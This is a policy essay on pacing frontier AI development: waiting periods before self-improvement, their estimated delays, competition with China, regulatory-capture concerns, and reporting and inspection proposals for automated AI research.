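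How much progress a company loses by waiting depends on how much the newer model helps. By rough estimates based on METR's pilot study, a model four months newer speeds up overall progress by 12% to 29%, so a company that did without it for 60 to 90 days would lose about one to four weeks of progress. A company four months ahead could lose that much and stay ahead, but a company with a rival a week or two behind could lose first place. The loss would grow as AI took over more of the research.

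Anthropic has started with a much shorter wait of 14 days before it uses any frontier-advancing model to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its models' parameters and improve the new model's alignment. Amodei called this delay "very substantial" for a race in which American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

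Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. He imagines six more generations of Claude after AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Fourteen days for each would add only 12 weeks in total.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The longer wait would start in January 2027 and cover every improvement, which Lifland calls a generous assumption.

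| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

By contrast, Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because six weeks is a large part of one company's lead but barely slows AI as a whole when Anthropic kept doing research and its rivals did not stop. A company that slows down alone therefore suffers most of the competitive harm and gets little of the safety benefit.

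### China and the limits of an American rule

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. If they kept up their pace while American companies lost two months, an American lead of four to eight months would shrink to two to six. The lead would probably shrink by less than that, because Chinese developers learn from American models and slower American progress would give them less to learn from.

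According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answers this objection by arguing that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. He supports three bills for this purpose, including the Chip Security Act.

Lifland thinks a slowdown would need to last many years, far longer than any American lead over China, so the two countries would need a deal. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate during the pause. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing to China.

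The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a deal that would delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. In an interview for Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo said companies should publish everything except their models' parameters, so that outsiders could check their work.

This plan would deliberately create close competition, and a secret project would seriously threaten it. In Kokotajlo's own 2019 model, a project that hoards its ideas gets ahead of those that publish theirs. The plan therefore depends on inspectors finding secret projects before they get far ahead.

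### Would the rules protect the current leaders?

Sacks, now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would shape the rules to their own advantage. He argued that large developers could absorb the fixed costs, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. If he is right, rules that depend on there being several leaders could reduce their number.

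The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Audits and resident evaluators cost money whatever a company's size. A waiting period costs little to comply with, and the burden falls on companies with the newest models. Amodei's proposals are mostly about frontier models, and a revenue threshold like New York's would exempt most start-ups. But exemptions leave a gap, because safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and customise, with few safeguards, as VandeHei and Allen note.

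A waiting period for all developers might also protect the leader from its nearest rivals by preserving the gap between them. This would depend on how the law defined "significantly greater capabilities". If the law compared each model with the developer's own earlier ones, a follower would have to wait even when it was only catching up. If it compared each model with the best in the industry, the follower could use its new model immediately and the gap would shrink. That definition would favour close competition, but it would also give companies a reason to let someone else go first.

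Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei proposed to limit the speed of a race his own company was winning. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and its shares began trading less than two weeks before the November essay. Amodei can answer that he wants the law to bind Anthropic as well. But Anthropic would gain a great deal if Congress adopted its definitions, which is a good reason for other people to write them.

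The government could abuse such powers too. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed law, though meant to stop any company from pulling away, could let the government slow down every developer except one it favoured.

### Measures that suit either outcome

Some measures would be useful whether or not one developer pulled ahead. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring standard reports on automated research. Companies would report what share of research contributions came from AI, how fast their algorithms were becoming more efficient, and how they divided research spending between people, computing for experiments and computing to run AI researchers. These figures would improve estimates of whether an intelligence explosion was likely and help detect one that had begun.

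The reports should cover internal models, because a company can use those for research months before the public sees them. Chan and colleagues would include the procedures for deciding how widely to use a model inside the company, how people supervise it, and any incidents. Regulators could use this information to check that companies were all observing the same waiting period if they stayed close, or to get an early warning if one pulled ahead.

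Self-reporting may not be enough. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside evaluators could test models before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies as government inspectors do at nuclear plants and banks. Anthropic now has resident evaluators, but it redacted parts of METR's October assessment, which shows that it will not make everything public. Evaluators would therefore need a way to give governments sensitive findings in confidence.

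Governments could also prepare emergency plans, share incident reports with other countries and fund ways to verify future agreements. Verification would help evenly matched companies trust one another, or help other countries check whether a single leader is keeping a promise of restraint. Chan and colleagues also want legal limits on how governments use AI, and access to capable AI for citizens who want to expose abuses. These safeguards matter even when several companies are evenly matched, because one government may have authority over them all.

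Better protection against model theft is harder to classify. It keeps dangerous models from criminals and hostile states, but it also preserves the leader's advantage, since theft is one way for rivals to catch up. A government that tightened security would therefore have more need for inspectors inside the leading company.

The choice of which companies must report also matters. Chan and colleagues suggest the strictest rules for companies at the frontier of automated research or above some fixed level of capability. If one developer pulled away, a fixed threshold would still cover its former rivals, but a rule based only on the frontier would not, even if their models had become more dangerous than any that exist today.
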